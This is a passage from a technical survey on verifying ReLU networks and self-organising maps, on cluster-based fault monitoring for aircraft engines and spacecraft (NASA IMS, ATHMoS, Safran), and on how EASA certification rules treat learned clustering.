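The result is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. Because the inputs could also be fractions, the network computes x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input x, which is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. An input that makes all these results zero solves the puzzle, so a verifier that can always find such an input can solve every puzzle of this kind. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 100 networks built in much this way. Half the puzzles have a solution and half don't, which makes the set useful for finding bugs in verification tools.

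### A two-unit example

Suppose a small network compares two temperature sensors, whose readings x1 and x2 both run from 0 to 1. It has two units and one output:

u1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

u2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

y = u1 + u2

The output is the size of the disagreement between the sensors. The requirement is that y never exceeds 1.5.

The check that needs the least computation uses interval bounds, which carry the lowest and highest possible values through the network. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so u1 lies between 0 and 1. The same holds for u2, so y lies between 0 and 2. These bounds are too loose to prove the requirement, even though it is true, because they treat the units separately and so allow both to equal 1 at once, which can't happen.

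An exact check goes through the four patterns.

| u1 | u2 | Inputs with this pattern | Output | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | x1 greater than x2 | x1 − x2 | 1 |
| Off | On | x2 greater than x1 | x2 − x1 | 1 |
| Off | Off | x1 equal to x2 | 0 | 0 |
| On | On | None | – | – |

The output therefore never exceeds 1. With two units this takes a minute, but each extra unit can double the length of the table.

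Two refinements of the interval check also prove the requirement. One splits the range of x1 at 0.5 and computes interval bounds for each half. If x1 is at most 0.5, u1 is at most 0.5 and u2 is at most 1, so y is at most 1.5. In the other half, the limits on u1 and u2 swap and y is again at most 1.5, which meets the requirement.

The other refinement replaces each unit with a sloping line above it. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2. Adding the lines for the two units gives

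y ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + (x2 − x1 + 1)/2 = 1

The readings cancel because the lines, unlike the intervals, include how each unit depends on the readings. The result is exact here, but in larger networks the lines usually give bounds somewhat wider than the true range.

### Exact search and over-approximation

*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) explains two important properties of a verification tool, soundness and completeness. A sound tool never proves a false property, and a complete tool never fails to prove a true one. Over-approximation, using interval or sloping linear bounds for example, computes a set that contains every possible output and perhaps some impossible ones. It is sound and fast but incomplete, so a failed proof may be a false alarm.

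Exact search is complete if it has enough time. Some tools hand the on-off choices to a general solver. Others use branch and bound, which first computes a quick bound on the whole region. If that doesn't prove the region safe, the tool splits the region or fixes one unit as on in one branch and off in the other, then tries again on each part. It can discard a branch as soon as the bound proves it safe, often long before it has fixed every unit. The leading tools now run over-approximation on graphics processors inside a branch-and-bound search.

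### The collision-avoidance networks

The historical test case is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Researchers trained 45 networks to approximate a very large table of scores for the possible advisories. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. Its five inputs describe the positions, directions and speeds of two aircraft, and its five outputs are the advisories' scores. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

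In theory, 300 units have 2^300 patterns, or about 2 × 10^90, but most of these can't occur with only five inputs. A layer of 50 units can cut a five-dimensional region into at most about 2.4 million pieces, so six layers allow at most about 2 × 10^38 patterns, which is still far too many to list.

In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues checked these networks with a solver called Reluplex. It temporarily allows a unit's output not to match its input total, repairs the mismatches one by one, and splits a unit into its on and off cases only when repairs keep failing. One of the ten properties in the test set requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a set limit when another aircraft is far away and much slower.

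According to Ladner and colleagues, the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition repeated them as 186 checks with a limit of 116 seconds each, and three tools settled all 186. The property held in 139 cases and failed in 47. A tool that ran on ordinary processors settled 183, with one penalty for a wrong or unsupported answer, so faster hardware doesn't explain all of the progress.

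These proofs cover one advisory at a time. An encounter between two aircraft lasts many seconds and involves several advisories, so proving that they will not collide also requires a model of how they fly.

### The 2026 competition

The annual competition has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track. In 2026 the track had 24 sets, with 3,373 checks on 467 networks that ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 checks, or 94 per cent. A deliberately simple tool, which tried a quick attack and then a quick bound, settled 46 per cent.

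The table gives the winner's results on some of the sets.

| Networks | Parameters | Checks | Proved | Violated | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Vision transformers, small images | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
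| Image classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool proved every property of the largest network but left more than a third of the checks on the small transformers unresolved. Difficulty also depends on how much the input is allowed to change, and some of the largest network's properties allow only one pixel to change.

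The second row is the most relevant to engines. Collins Aerospace supplied three networks that estimate a component's remaining life from 400 to 800 sensor values. Some of the properties to be verified limit how much the estimate may change when up to 16 values are wrong by between 5 and 40 per cent. Others require the estimate to stay within a stated range whenever the inputs stay within theirs, much like the requirements for the sensor check. Seven tools settled all 62 properties. For problems of this kind, a developer can no longer reject a ReLU network on the grounds that it can't be verified.

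Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. One unfinished tool gave 955 such answers, partly because of a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. The other seven gave 180 between them, including one from the winner.

The organisers can't catch every error, because they usually don't know the right answer. If one tool reports "safe" and another "violated", the second has to produce an input that breaks the property. A wrong "safe" therefore goes unnoticed unless some other tool finds such an input. On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool that came tenth overall reported all 200 properties as proved, while no other tool proved more than 123. This may be a real advance, but the benchmark's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound tools.

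Rounding also causes problems. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that fell outside the input limits by up to a small tolerance, so "safe" and "violated" could in principle both count as correct for the same property. The 2026 rules apply the input limits exactly and allow a tolerance of 0.0001 only on the output.

### Proofs that someone else can check

An engineer can confirm a violation by running the network on the offending input, but a "safe" answer needs a certificate. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes this certificate as a tree that repeats the tool's search. Each branching point records a split into cases, and each leaf holds numbers that prove its case impossible. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) uses exact fractions for these numbers so that rounding can't affect the check.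 For a plain map, the certificate for each forbidden prototype is a single leaf, the set of multipliers described earlier, while a network's certificate can be a tree with a huge number of leaves. Ladner and colleagues regard compulsory certificates as a longer-term goal for the competition.

A certificate may also apply to a different network from the one deployed. Developers usually train a network in one program, export it to another format, verify the exported copy and run a third version on the aircraft's hardware. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) point out in *TorchLean* that each conversion can change the network's behaviour and that most proofs assume exact arithmetic. They define the network once in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and base both running and verifying it on that definition.

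This strictness limits what can be proved and slows computation. On 30 properties of small networks that read handwritten digits, the bounds replayed in Lean proved six, while a conventional tool reported 13 as safe without a Lean check. In another experiment, one stage of work on a neural controller took about 0.015 seconds in ordinary software and about 1,212 seconds with Lean's exact model of computer arithmetic. Daggitt (2026) warns that even writing down a large network can crash a proof assistant.

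AI now writes some verification tools. Two researchers built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It came second in the 2026 competition, settling 3,108 checks with no penalties, but nobody has proved the program itself correct.

In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write small programs that check the answers of general logic solvers, along with machine-checked proofs that these programs never accept a false answer. A person reviewed only the specifications. The project also found cases where z3, a solver that many verification tools rely on, wrongly reported "no solution". In *LLM2Cert* (2026), language models produce certificates that a solver and Lean check.

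Philipp's checkers handle general logic and arithmetic, not neural networks, but they may suit a frozen map well. They accept proofs that multiply inequalities by constants and add them to reach a contradiction, and a map's linear programmes produce proofs of this kind. An engineer could probably submit those proofs without any new theory about maps. A proof about a deep network would also have to include the whole tree of cases.

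### Clustering on features from a deep network

Self-organising maps work poorly on raw images and vibration signals, because two pictures of the same crack can differ in almost every pixel. A common hybrid therefore uses a deep network, called an encoder, to turn each input into a short list of numbers, called features. The clustering method then groups the inputs by their features.

All the geometry of the cells still holds in feature space. If the features are z and the prototypes w_i, the best-matching unit is the one with the largest score

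s_i = 2w_i·z − ‖w_i‖²

because the term ‖z‖² cancels, as it did for the plain map. This score is linear in z, so an engineer can add it to a ReLU encoder as one more layer and give the combination to any of the competition's tools. But the proof then has all the difficulty of the encoder.

A quicker method bounds how much the encoder stretches distances. If it never stretches them by more than a factor L, and the robustness radius in feature space is r, no change to the signal smaller than r/L can change the answer. Multiplying the largest stretch factors of all the layers gives a safe value of L. For six layers that each stretch by at most 3, L is 3^6 = 729, so a comfortable radius of 0.5 in feature space guarantees robustness only to signal changes smaller than about 0.0007. The smallest valid L is often much lower, because no single input stretches every layer to its maximum. Khan and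 colleagues therefore control the stretching during training.

An encoder can also weaken the map's best warning sign, the distance to the nearest prototype. In the two-unit example, the features are u1 and u2. Two healthy sensors that agree give (0, 0), but so do two broken sensors that both read 5,000 degrees. A map of the raw readings would place the faulty readings far from every prototype, but in feature space they coincide with a healthy one.

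One of the 2026 problem sets shows how wide the gap between features and inputs can be. It concerns chatbots that must recognise certain questions, such as whether the user is talking to a machine. A language model turns each sentence into features, and a small network with 128 hidden units classifies them. The designers reworded each sentence in several ways, took the smallest box containing the resulting features, and asked whether the network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The best tools settled all 1,080 boxes, of which 418 were safe and 662 contained a counterexample. But there may be no sentence that produces the features in a counterexample. A proof that a box is safe also doesn't cover new rewordings whose features fall outside it.

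Attackers can exploit deep clustering in practice. Chhabra, Sekhari and Mohapatra (2022), in *On the Robustness of Deep Clustering Models*, trained a network to make small changes to images, using only the outputs of the system under attack. The changes badly disrupted several leading methods and a commercial service that groups photographs of faces. The defences the researchers tried didn't stop the attack.

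### Letting clusters propose what to prove

Clustering can also help to verify a network that does no clustering itself. Most robustness proofs cover a small neighbourhood around one chosen input, and someone has to decide how large that neighbourhood should be. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2018) sets the size by clustering the data.

1. A version of k-means groups the labelled examples and keeps splitting the groups until each contains only one label.
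2. Each group defines a region around its centre.
3. Reluplex searches the region for an input to which the network gives a different label.
4. If it finds one, the region shrinks and the search starts again. If it proves that there is none, the region is safe.

DeepSafe can also prove a weaker property, that the network never gives one particular wrong label in a region. In a collision-avoidance system, confusing two gentle turns may matter less than advising "turn left" where "turn right" is needed. DeepSafe found regions of both kinds, as well as new counterexamples, on the ACAS Xu networks and on handwritten digits.

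Because the solver constructs the proofs, poor clustering can waste time but can't make a false proof pass. The method assumes, without checking, that every input in a region should have the same label as the examples there. If data from some damaged engines would fall between the healthy examples, but no such engines were in the dataset, DeepSafe may prove that the network labels all those damaged engines "healthy".

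### Accuracy against tractability

The case for deep networks is strongest for images. Ordinary deep networks correctly classify well over 95 per cent of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and prototypes that are themselves pictures are far less accurate. Networks lose much of this accuracy when developers train them to be provable. One network in the 2026 competition was trained so that tools could verify it against changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range in every pixel. It classified 83.5 per cent of the photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness to these changes for 66.0 per cent. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures for a similar network were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent.

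A wider version of the first network was more accurate, at 85.4 per cent, but the proved share fell to 60.3 per cent. The tool ran out of time on 14.3 per cent of the photographs, up from 6.6 per cent. The extra timeouts are more than enough to explain the fall, so the wider network may be just as robust but harder to verify.

The case for simple models is stronger when the inputs are a handful of meaningful measurements. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2019) argues that complex and simple models often perform about equally well on such data. The same can be true of easy images. In George and colleagues' experiments, a linear classifier correctly classified 349 of 360 digit images, each 8 by 8 pixels. Lean confirmed that 318 of those answers would stay the same if every input changed by 0.02, taking an average of 0.032 milliseconds each.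 On the larger digits discussed earlier, Voráček and Hein's prototypes were slightly more accurate than the best network with a firm guarantee, and they were easier to prove robust.

Results on digit data may not hold for engines. Tambon and colleagues reviewed 217 papers on certifying machine learning and noted little variety in the data sets and models. A developer can't choose between the two kinds of model from the literature alone and has to train both on the same engine data.

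A comparison between a map and a network should count missed faults as well as proofs. Suppose that among 1,000 engines with cracked bearings, a map finds 900 and a network finds 970. No proof about the map makes up for returning 70 more faulty engines to service. If the map finds 965, the difference is small enough for the map's other advantages to decide the choice. An engineer can read its prototypes, an authority can check its proofs with a few lines of code, and an unusual reading can be recognised by its large distance from the nearest prototype. The ACAS Xu and Collins results have weakened the argument that only simple models can be verified, but engineers still cannot interpret a network's 13,000 weights, even with verification tools.

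## Using clusters to monitor other equipment and software

A map can monitor an engine, a satellite or another piece of software without controlling it. A large distance from the nearest prototype marks a reading as unusual, so the map can raise an alarm when the system's behaviour changes. Engineers propose learned clustering for monitoring more often than for any other job in critical systems, partly because it needs no examples of faults, which are scarce in well-maintained machines.

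### From normal records to an alarm

Many spacecraft still raise an alarm only when a single reading leaves a preset range, according to *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (2026). These limits miss what Xu and Saleh call contextual anomalies, which are normal values that occur in the wrong circumstances. For example, a turbine temperature that is normal during a climb may indicate a fault during cruise.

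A cluster-based monitor compares all the readings at once.

1. Engineers collect records of normal operation and scale the readings.
2. A program clusters the records and stores the clusters, as prototypes or as boxes.
3. In service, the monitor measures the distance from each new reading to the nearest cluster.
4. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

Suppose a monitor stores two boxes for an engine, with speed and temperature scaled to run from 0 to 1.

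| Box | Speed | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 0.4–0.5 | 0.3–0.5 |
| Climb | 0.8–0.9 | 0.7–0.9 |

A new reading has a speed of 0.45 and a temperature of 0.80. Separate limits on speed and temperature would accept it, because both values occur in normal operation. But it lies 0.30 from the cruise box and 0.35 from the climb box, so its score is the smaller distance, 0.30, which would trigger an alarm at a threshold of 0.1. The whole score comes from the temperature, so a mechanic could start by investigating that. This could mislead the mechanic if the engine was climbing with a stuck speed sensor, because the temperature would be right and the speed wrong.

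### Setting the threshold

A lower threshold catches more faults but also raises more false alarms. Suppose engineers test a monitor on 10,000 healthy flights and 100 flights with a known fault. They then use it on a fleet that makes a million flights a year, and one flight in 10,000 has the fault.

| Threshold | Healthy flights flagged (%) | Faulty flights caught (%) | False alarms a year | True alarms a year | Share of alarms that are true (%) |
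|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 98 | 49,995 | 98 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 90 | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 70 | 1,000 | 70 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 40 | 100 | 40 | 29 |

At a threshold of 2, nearly half the alarms in the test were true (90 out of 190), but in service fewer than one in 100 is. The monitor hasn't changed, but faults are about 100 times rarer in service than in the test. In general,

share of true alarms = p·c / (p·c + (1 − p)·f)

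where p is the share of flights with a fault, c the share of those that the monitor catches, and f the share of healthy flights that it flags. For half the alarms to be true, f has to be about as small as p. Mechanics who find 111 healthy engines for every faulty one are likely to stop taking the alarms seriously.

False alarms tend to come in runs. A week of flying through desert dust, for instance, could cause one every day. Requiring an alarm on two flights in a row would therefore remove fewer of them than if they were independent. If they were independent, then at a threshold of 2 the requirement would reduce the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, while the share of faults caught would fall only from 90 to 81 per cent.

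### NASA's Inductive Monitoring System

NASA's Inductive Monitoring System stores clusters as boxes, like those in the engine example. For each training record in turn, the system finds the box with the nearest centre (Iverson, Martin and colleagues, 2012, *General Purpose Data-Driven System Monitoring for Space Operations*). If that centre is within a set radius, the box expands to include the record, with some margin. Otherwise the record starts a new, small box. The resulting boxes depend on the order of the records. Iverson and colleagues consider this an advantage because records from the same phase of operation tend to end up together.

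The International Space Station uses four large gyroscopes to control its orientation, and some have worn out and needed replacing. For each gyroscope, the system learned from seven to ten months of data, with 13 values per record, such as vibration, bearing temperature and electric current. It then scored new data every second on a flight controller's console. NASA described this as the first data-driven health monitoring in the Station's mission control. In June 2009, NASA certified a version for the Station's cooling system. The certified tool advises people on the ground. Iverson and colleagues describe how NASA deployed the system, not how many faults it caught.

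The test rocket Ares I-X was a harder case because it was new and had no records, so the team trained the system on data from similar Space Shuttle equipment. Everything the system flagged was a difference between Shuttle and Ares operations. The monitored equipment never failed, so the launch campaign didn't test whether the system would miss a fault. The system did better in a prototype space habitat in the Arizona desert, where it detected a data network failure on the first day of operation that the operators had missed.

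Like other monitors trained on supposedly normal data, the system treats any fault in that data as normal. Iverson and colleagues sometimes used another program to remove outliers before training, but this can also remove rare but healthy conditions.

If a sensor stops sending data, the system drops that reading from every box. This removes one term from the sum, which can't increase the distance to a box, so losing a sensor can't cause a false alarm but can hide a fault. In the engine example, losing the temperature reading would cut the score from 0.30 to zero.

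Computing power is rarely an obstacle. On a test bench for the TacSat-3 satellite, the system checked ten spacecraft components against more than 1,000 boxes and used less than 1 per cent of the processor's time. But according to the magazine Tech Briefs, the scores aren't standardised across systems, so a distance of 2 may be trivial for one machine and serious for another.

NASA also flew the system and a second data-driven tool on an F/A-18 jet to monitor its engines. The tools often agreed, but each showed some anomalies more strongly than the other did. This supports using both, although each extra monitor adds its own false alarms.

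### Maps of engine health

Cottrell, Gaubert and colleagues (2009), in *Fault prediction in aircraft engines using Self-Organizing Maps*, studied 91 aircraft engines over 500 to 800 flights each. In a plot of the raw data from five of them, each engine formed its own cluster, and exhaust temperature rose and fell with the outside air temperature. A map of these raw data would have been a poor one because it would largely have sorted them by engine and weather.

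They therefore fitted a linear model that predicts seven engine readings from 13 flight conditions and the engine's identity, and gave the map only the difference:

corrected value = reading − value expected for this engine in these conditions

A self-organising map can monitor aircraft engines using the difference between each reading and its normal value in the same operating conditions. For example, if an engine normally runs at 600 degrees in those conditions and now reads 612, the map receives 12. In one study, researchers trained a map of 20 by 20 prototypes on these corrected values and drew each engine's path across it, flight by flight. *Aircraft engine health monitoring using Self-Organizing Maps* (Côme, Cottrell and colleagues, 2010) added a step that detects sudden changes before the data reach the map.

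The 2009 study gives no detection rate and leaves matching paths to faults for later work. The correction subtracts each engine's own average, so an engine that had the same fault on every recorded flight would look normal.

Bellas, Bouveyron and colleagues (2015) reported detection rates in *Anomaly detection based on confidence intervals using SOM*. They trained a map of 7 by 7 prototypes on 2,000 corrected records from 16 healthy engines and set the threshold at the distance within which 99 per cent of these records fell. Real faults were too rare to test with, so they added the patterns of 12 known defects, supplied by experts at the engine maker Snecma, to the test data.

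The map detected almost all the defects, but between 11 and 26 per cent of its alarms were false, depending on the defect. When each cell had its own threshold, this rose to between 43 and 55 per cent. Each cell had only about 40 training records, so its 99 per cent limit was roughly the largest distance that happened to occur among them.

Even the better figures would not hold in service. The threshold is meant to flag about 1 per cent of healthy flights, as in the second row of the threshold table. If faults are as rare as in that row, almost all the alarms would be false.

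Snecma later became Safran Aircraft Engines, where the method was scaled up to a fleet of engines. In 2020, Forest, Cochard and colleagues processed a year of data from 1,000 engines, about a million flights, in *Large-scale Vibration Monitoring of Aircraft Engines from Operational Data using Self-organized Models*. They reduced each flight to one vibration level for each of 15 bands of shaft speed, and trained maps of 8 by 8 prototypes.

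The training data included abnormal flights, so some prototypes represent them. One represents the flat signal caused by a switched-off sensor or a data error. A new flight with that problem lies close to this prototype, so distance to the nearest prototype isn't enough to detect it. Experts therefore labelled the regions of the map, and a flight assigned to an abnormal region triggers an alert.

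Each engine tends to stay in one region of the map. For one engine, only 16 of 684 flights fell outside its usual region. A sudden jump can be an early warning of wear, but Forest and colleagues point out that maintenance or a fold in the map can also cause one. An expert on the ground has time to find the cause.

### Monitoring on the ground and in orbit

*AI-based Novelty Detection in Space Operations* (Helmsauer, Del Moro and colleagues, 2025) describes ATHMoS, a learned monitor that the German Space Operations Center has used since 2022 to check more than 1,000 kinds of measurement for two radar satellites. A variant of DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that groups points in crowded regions and leaves out isolated ones, removes obvious outliers from the training data before another algorithm learns to score new data.

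ATHMoS analyses windows of 1.5 hours that start every half hour, and gives high priority only to deviations that last. Neighbouring windows share two-thirds of their data, so a brief glitch can affect three in a row. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence of a lasting deviation than it seems. Helmsauer and colleagues report that, for most continuous readings, such as voltages and temperatures, the system found all relevant anomalies in the period they analysed. They now concentrate on false alarms, many of which come from planned manoeuvres or from status flags and counters.

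ATHMoS processes archived data once a day. Developers want to move such monitors on board because, as Málek (2025) explains in *Hera AI FDIR*, limited bandwidth and delays hinder analysis on the ground. Memory need not prevent this, since Goetze (2026), in *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices*, fitted neural detectors into 0.36 to 6.25 per cent of the memory of a CubeSat, a very small satellite. However, Helmsauer and colleagues mention a French experiment that combined DBSCAN with another detector and struggled to detect anomalies quickly in orbit. Helmsauer's team planned its own on-board trial for a CubeSat due for launch in early 2026.

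Clusters can also help explain an alarm raised by another method. In *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites*, Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2026) used a neural network to detect faults in a satellite's four reaction wheels, which spin to turn the satellite. They sorted the activity in one of the network's inner layers into 50 clusters and counted how often each type of fault occurred in each cluster. Suppose a new alarm belongs 80 per cent to cluster A and 20 per cent to cluster B. If 90 per cent of the examples in A and 40 per cent of those in B were sudden steps, the estimated probability of a step is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80.

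The detector was almost perfect on five types of artificial fault, but these were as strong as the signal itself, and the signs of early wear would be much fainter. Capelli and colleagues kept the false-alarm rate below one in 1,000, but if the satellite made one check a minute, it could still raise more than one false alarm a day.

### Boxes inside a neural network

A classifier trained only on cars and lorries will label a horse as one or the other. Its confidence score is an unreliable warning, because networks often assign high confidence to unfamiliar inputs. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) instead monitor the activations, which are the output values of the units in the network's inner layers.

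1. For each class, they record the activations for all the training inputs that the network classifies correctly.
2. K-means sorts these records into clusters, adding clusters until another one brings little improvement.
3. A box around each cluster stores the lowest and highest value of every unit.
4. In service, the monitor accepts an answer only if the activations fall inside one of the boxes for that class. Otherwise it returns "don't know".

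In their small example with two units, the box for one class runs from 0 to 0.04 on the first unit and 0.27 to 0.39 on the second. If the network assigned an input to this class with activations of 0.10 and 0.30, the monitor would reject the answer because 0.10 is outside the first range.

They tested the method on four sets of images, training each network on some of the classes and then showing it all of them. The monitor took less than a millisecond per image. Most false alarms came from boxes that were too tight. When they also used the test images of known classes to draw the boxes, the false alarms disappeared and the monitor usually caught about as many unfamiliar images as before. On handwritten digits, with five known and five unknown classes, enlarging the boxes by about 9 per cent was enough to remove the false alarms.

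A box around a cluster also encloses empty space, so an unfamiliar input can land inside it. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, measure how well the clusters fill their boxes, which helps in choosing the clustering settings. They also build monitors that use both the network's right and wrong answers.

A more basic limit is that the monitor depends on the network's own layers. If healthy and broken sensors produce the same activations, as in the two-unit network in the previous section, the monitor can't distinguish them, although one that checks the raw readings could.

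### When safety depends on the monitor

Suppose a neural network controls an engine's fuel and gives an unsafe command about once in 10,000 hours, but the limit for hazardous failures is once in ten million hours. If a separate monitor catches 999 of every 1,000 unsafe commands and switches to a safe fallback, unsafe commands reach the engine only about once in ten million hours. The developer then has to prove much less about the network and can concentrate on the monitor, which is usually simpler. The general safety standard IEC 61508 calls this kind of monitor a "safety bag".

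The calculation holds only if the network and the monitor fail independently. If one in 100 of the network's unsafe commands has a cause that also keeps the monitor from detecting it, such as a faulty sensor that both rely on, unsafe commands reach the engine about once in 900,000 hours. That is 11 times as often as calculated, and improving the monitor's clusters won't help much. The monitor needs its own sensors, and preferably its own processor and power supply.

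Engineers also need evidence for the miss rate. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a monitor misses fewer than one fault in 1,000, they would have to test it on about 3,000 independent faults without a miss. Bellas and colleagues had 12 defect patterns, and the monitors for NASA's learning network were tested on two simulated failures. Simulation can supply thousands of examples, but only of faults that engineers have foreseen.

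False alarms matter more once the monitor can switch something off. If it flags 1 per cent of healthy flights, the fallback takes over on those flights, so the fallback has to be safe in ordinary use as well as in emergencies. For a sensor check, the fallback could be a second sensor or a cautious fixed fuel schedule. Identical monitors on both engines could also react to the same dust cloud and put both engines on the fallback at once. Where no safe fallback exists, as on a badly damaged aircraft, the pilot learns from an alarm that the network is unreliable but has nothing better to use.

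One advantage of using frozen clusters as a monitor is that engineers can prove exactly which readings it will accept. The distance threshold rejects extreme readings in a map's unbounded outer cells, but even a small accepted region may contain a dangerous combination of readings that never occurred in training.

### When normal behaviour changes

Wear changes a machine's normal readings. An ageing engine typically runs hotter for the same thrust, so its readings move away from the clusters learned when it was new, and a frozen monitor raises more and more false alarms. Forest and colleagues call a map "only a snapshot of past flights" and advise retraining it periodically. NASA regularly updated its boxes for the Space Station's cooling system as the Station gained modules and crew.

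Retraining can cause a monitor to miss a slowly developing fault. Suppose a bearing's temperature has been steady for a year and then starts to rise by 0.2 degrees a day. A monitor compares each day's reading with the average of the past 30 days and raises an alarm at a difference of 5 degrees. Because the average rises too, the difference never exceeds about 3 degrees, and the monitor raises no alarm even when the bearing is 20 degrees too hot. With an average over the past 365 days, the alarm would come after about 26 days, but the threshold would also have to allow for seasonal changes in temperature. If this raises the threshold to 30 degrees, the alarm comes after about seven months.

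ATHMoS therefore uses two models. One learns from the past year and is the baseline for seasonal and long-term changes, and the other learns from the past month. The system retrains the first every week and the second every day, leaving out anomalies it already gave high priority. This keeps the models from learning to treat detected faults as normal, but they can still do so with faults that grow too slowly to trigger an alarm. Engineers can also reclassify an alarm that had a harmless cause.

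Such frequent retraining is reasonable for a tool that advises engineers on the ground, but much harder to justify for a monitor that can switch off a fuel controller, because every new set of clusters needs a new inspection. An alternative is to freeze the clusters and correct the readings for age. Bellas and colleagues included engine age in their linear model, so their map compares an old engine with what is usual at that age. But ordinary wear then looks normal no matter how advanced it is, so the engine still needs fixed limits on quantities such as exhaust temperature.

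Comparing engines can help show when a frozen monitor is out of date. If the distances grow on one engine, that engine probably has a fault. If they grow across the whole fleet, the monitor may need retraining, but engineers should first rule out a shared cause such as a bad batch of parts.

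## How current certification rules treat learned clustering

Certification rules rarely mention self-organising maps by name. How they treat a map depends mainly on whether people labelled its training data, whether it keeps learning in service, and how much harm its failure could do. In European aviation, a frozen map trained without labels could currently be approved only for functions whose failure would have minor effects. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) doesn't accept learning in service at any level.

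### Assurance levels in aviation

DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, sets 26 objectives at Level D and 71 at Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, EASA uses the same scale to limit the technology.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must exercise | Learning from labelled data | Learning from unlabelled data |
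|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every condition, shown to affect its decision | Not accepted | Not accepted |
| B | Hazardous | Every decision, both ways | Not accepted | Not accepted |
| C | Major | Every statement | Accepted | Not accepted |
| D | Minor | No set share of the code | Accepted | Accepted |

Even at Level A, the coverage tests reveal little about a map. With prototypes A, B and C from the earlier example, the input (1, 1) alone exercises the whole program. The program's one real decision is whether the current prototype is closer than the best so far, which is true for A and false for B and C. If someone had labelled C "healthy" by mistake, coverage would still be 100 per cent.

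The prototypes fit DO-178C's category of "parameter data item", a separate file of values that influences how a program behaves. Developers have to verify that the file is correct and complete. Engine software can store tables of fuel flow against shaft speed in such files, and an engineer can check each entry against a requirement or a rig test. However, no requirement specifies a prototype's values, such as a temperature of 0.62 for prototype 37.

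Level D is the only level at which EASA would accept a self-organising map. At this level, developers don't have to measure structural coverage or trace source code to detailed requirements, which are the two checks that work worst for a map. They mainly have to show that the software meets its high-level requirements, and they can use a labelled test set to show this for a map.

### What EASA accepts and refuses

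EASA set the lower limit on unlabelled data because some ways of showing compliance are less mature. It singles out generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a component may perform in service than in development. It also requires the applicant to confirm that the system is not capable of online learning. The concept paper is guidance, not law, but EASA can refer to it in a certification project.

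The limits exclude the sensor check in the fuel computer described earlier. If the check could cut thrust on both engines during take-off, it would need Level A, and even a "major" effect would require Level C. A map that only suggested an early inspection might qualify for Level D if a missed fault had no more than a minor effect.

Developers can normally lower a component's assurance level by adding an independent one, so that both have to fail before an accident. EASA doesn't allow this reduction for items inside a machine-learning component. Read literally, this rule means an independent monitor around a map wouldn't make the map easier to approve, even though it would make the engine safer.

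EASA also classifies systems by how much authority they have, separately from the assurance levels A to D. Level 1 systems assist a person. Level 2 systems can act by themselves while a person oversees and can override them, and Level 3 systems have full authority. A pilot normally can't override an engine computer's choice of temperature reading, so the sensor check might count as Level 3, which the second issue doesn't cover.

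Labels could make Level C possible. EASA says the boundaries between types of learning are soft, and suggests that developers of an unsupervised model might build a supervised model that mirrors it to support some of the objectives. For example, a self-organising map could produce candidate groups, experts could label the records, and the developer could then train a classifier by learning vector quantisation. This classifier also picks the nearest prototype, so the earlier proofs would still hold. EASA would have to agree that the result counts as supervised learning, but it fits the agency's definition. The approach doesn't help where experts can't tell which label a record should have.

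### The European rules in preparation

In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposed rules on AI. EASA describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the European Union's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace, they cover supervised and unsupervised learning and leave other techniques for later. The inclusion of unsupervised learning is a step forward for self-organising maps, which learn without labels.

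EASA's proposed AI rules don't bind anyone yet. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet published its responses in September. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation, so an engine manufacturer can't yet know exactly what it will have to show.

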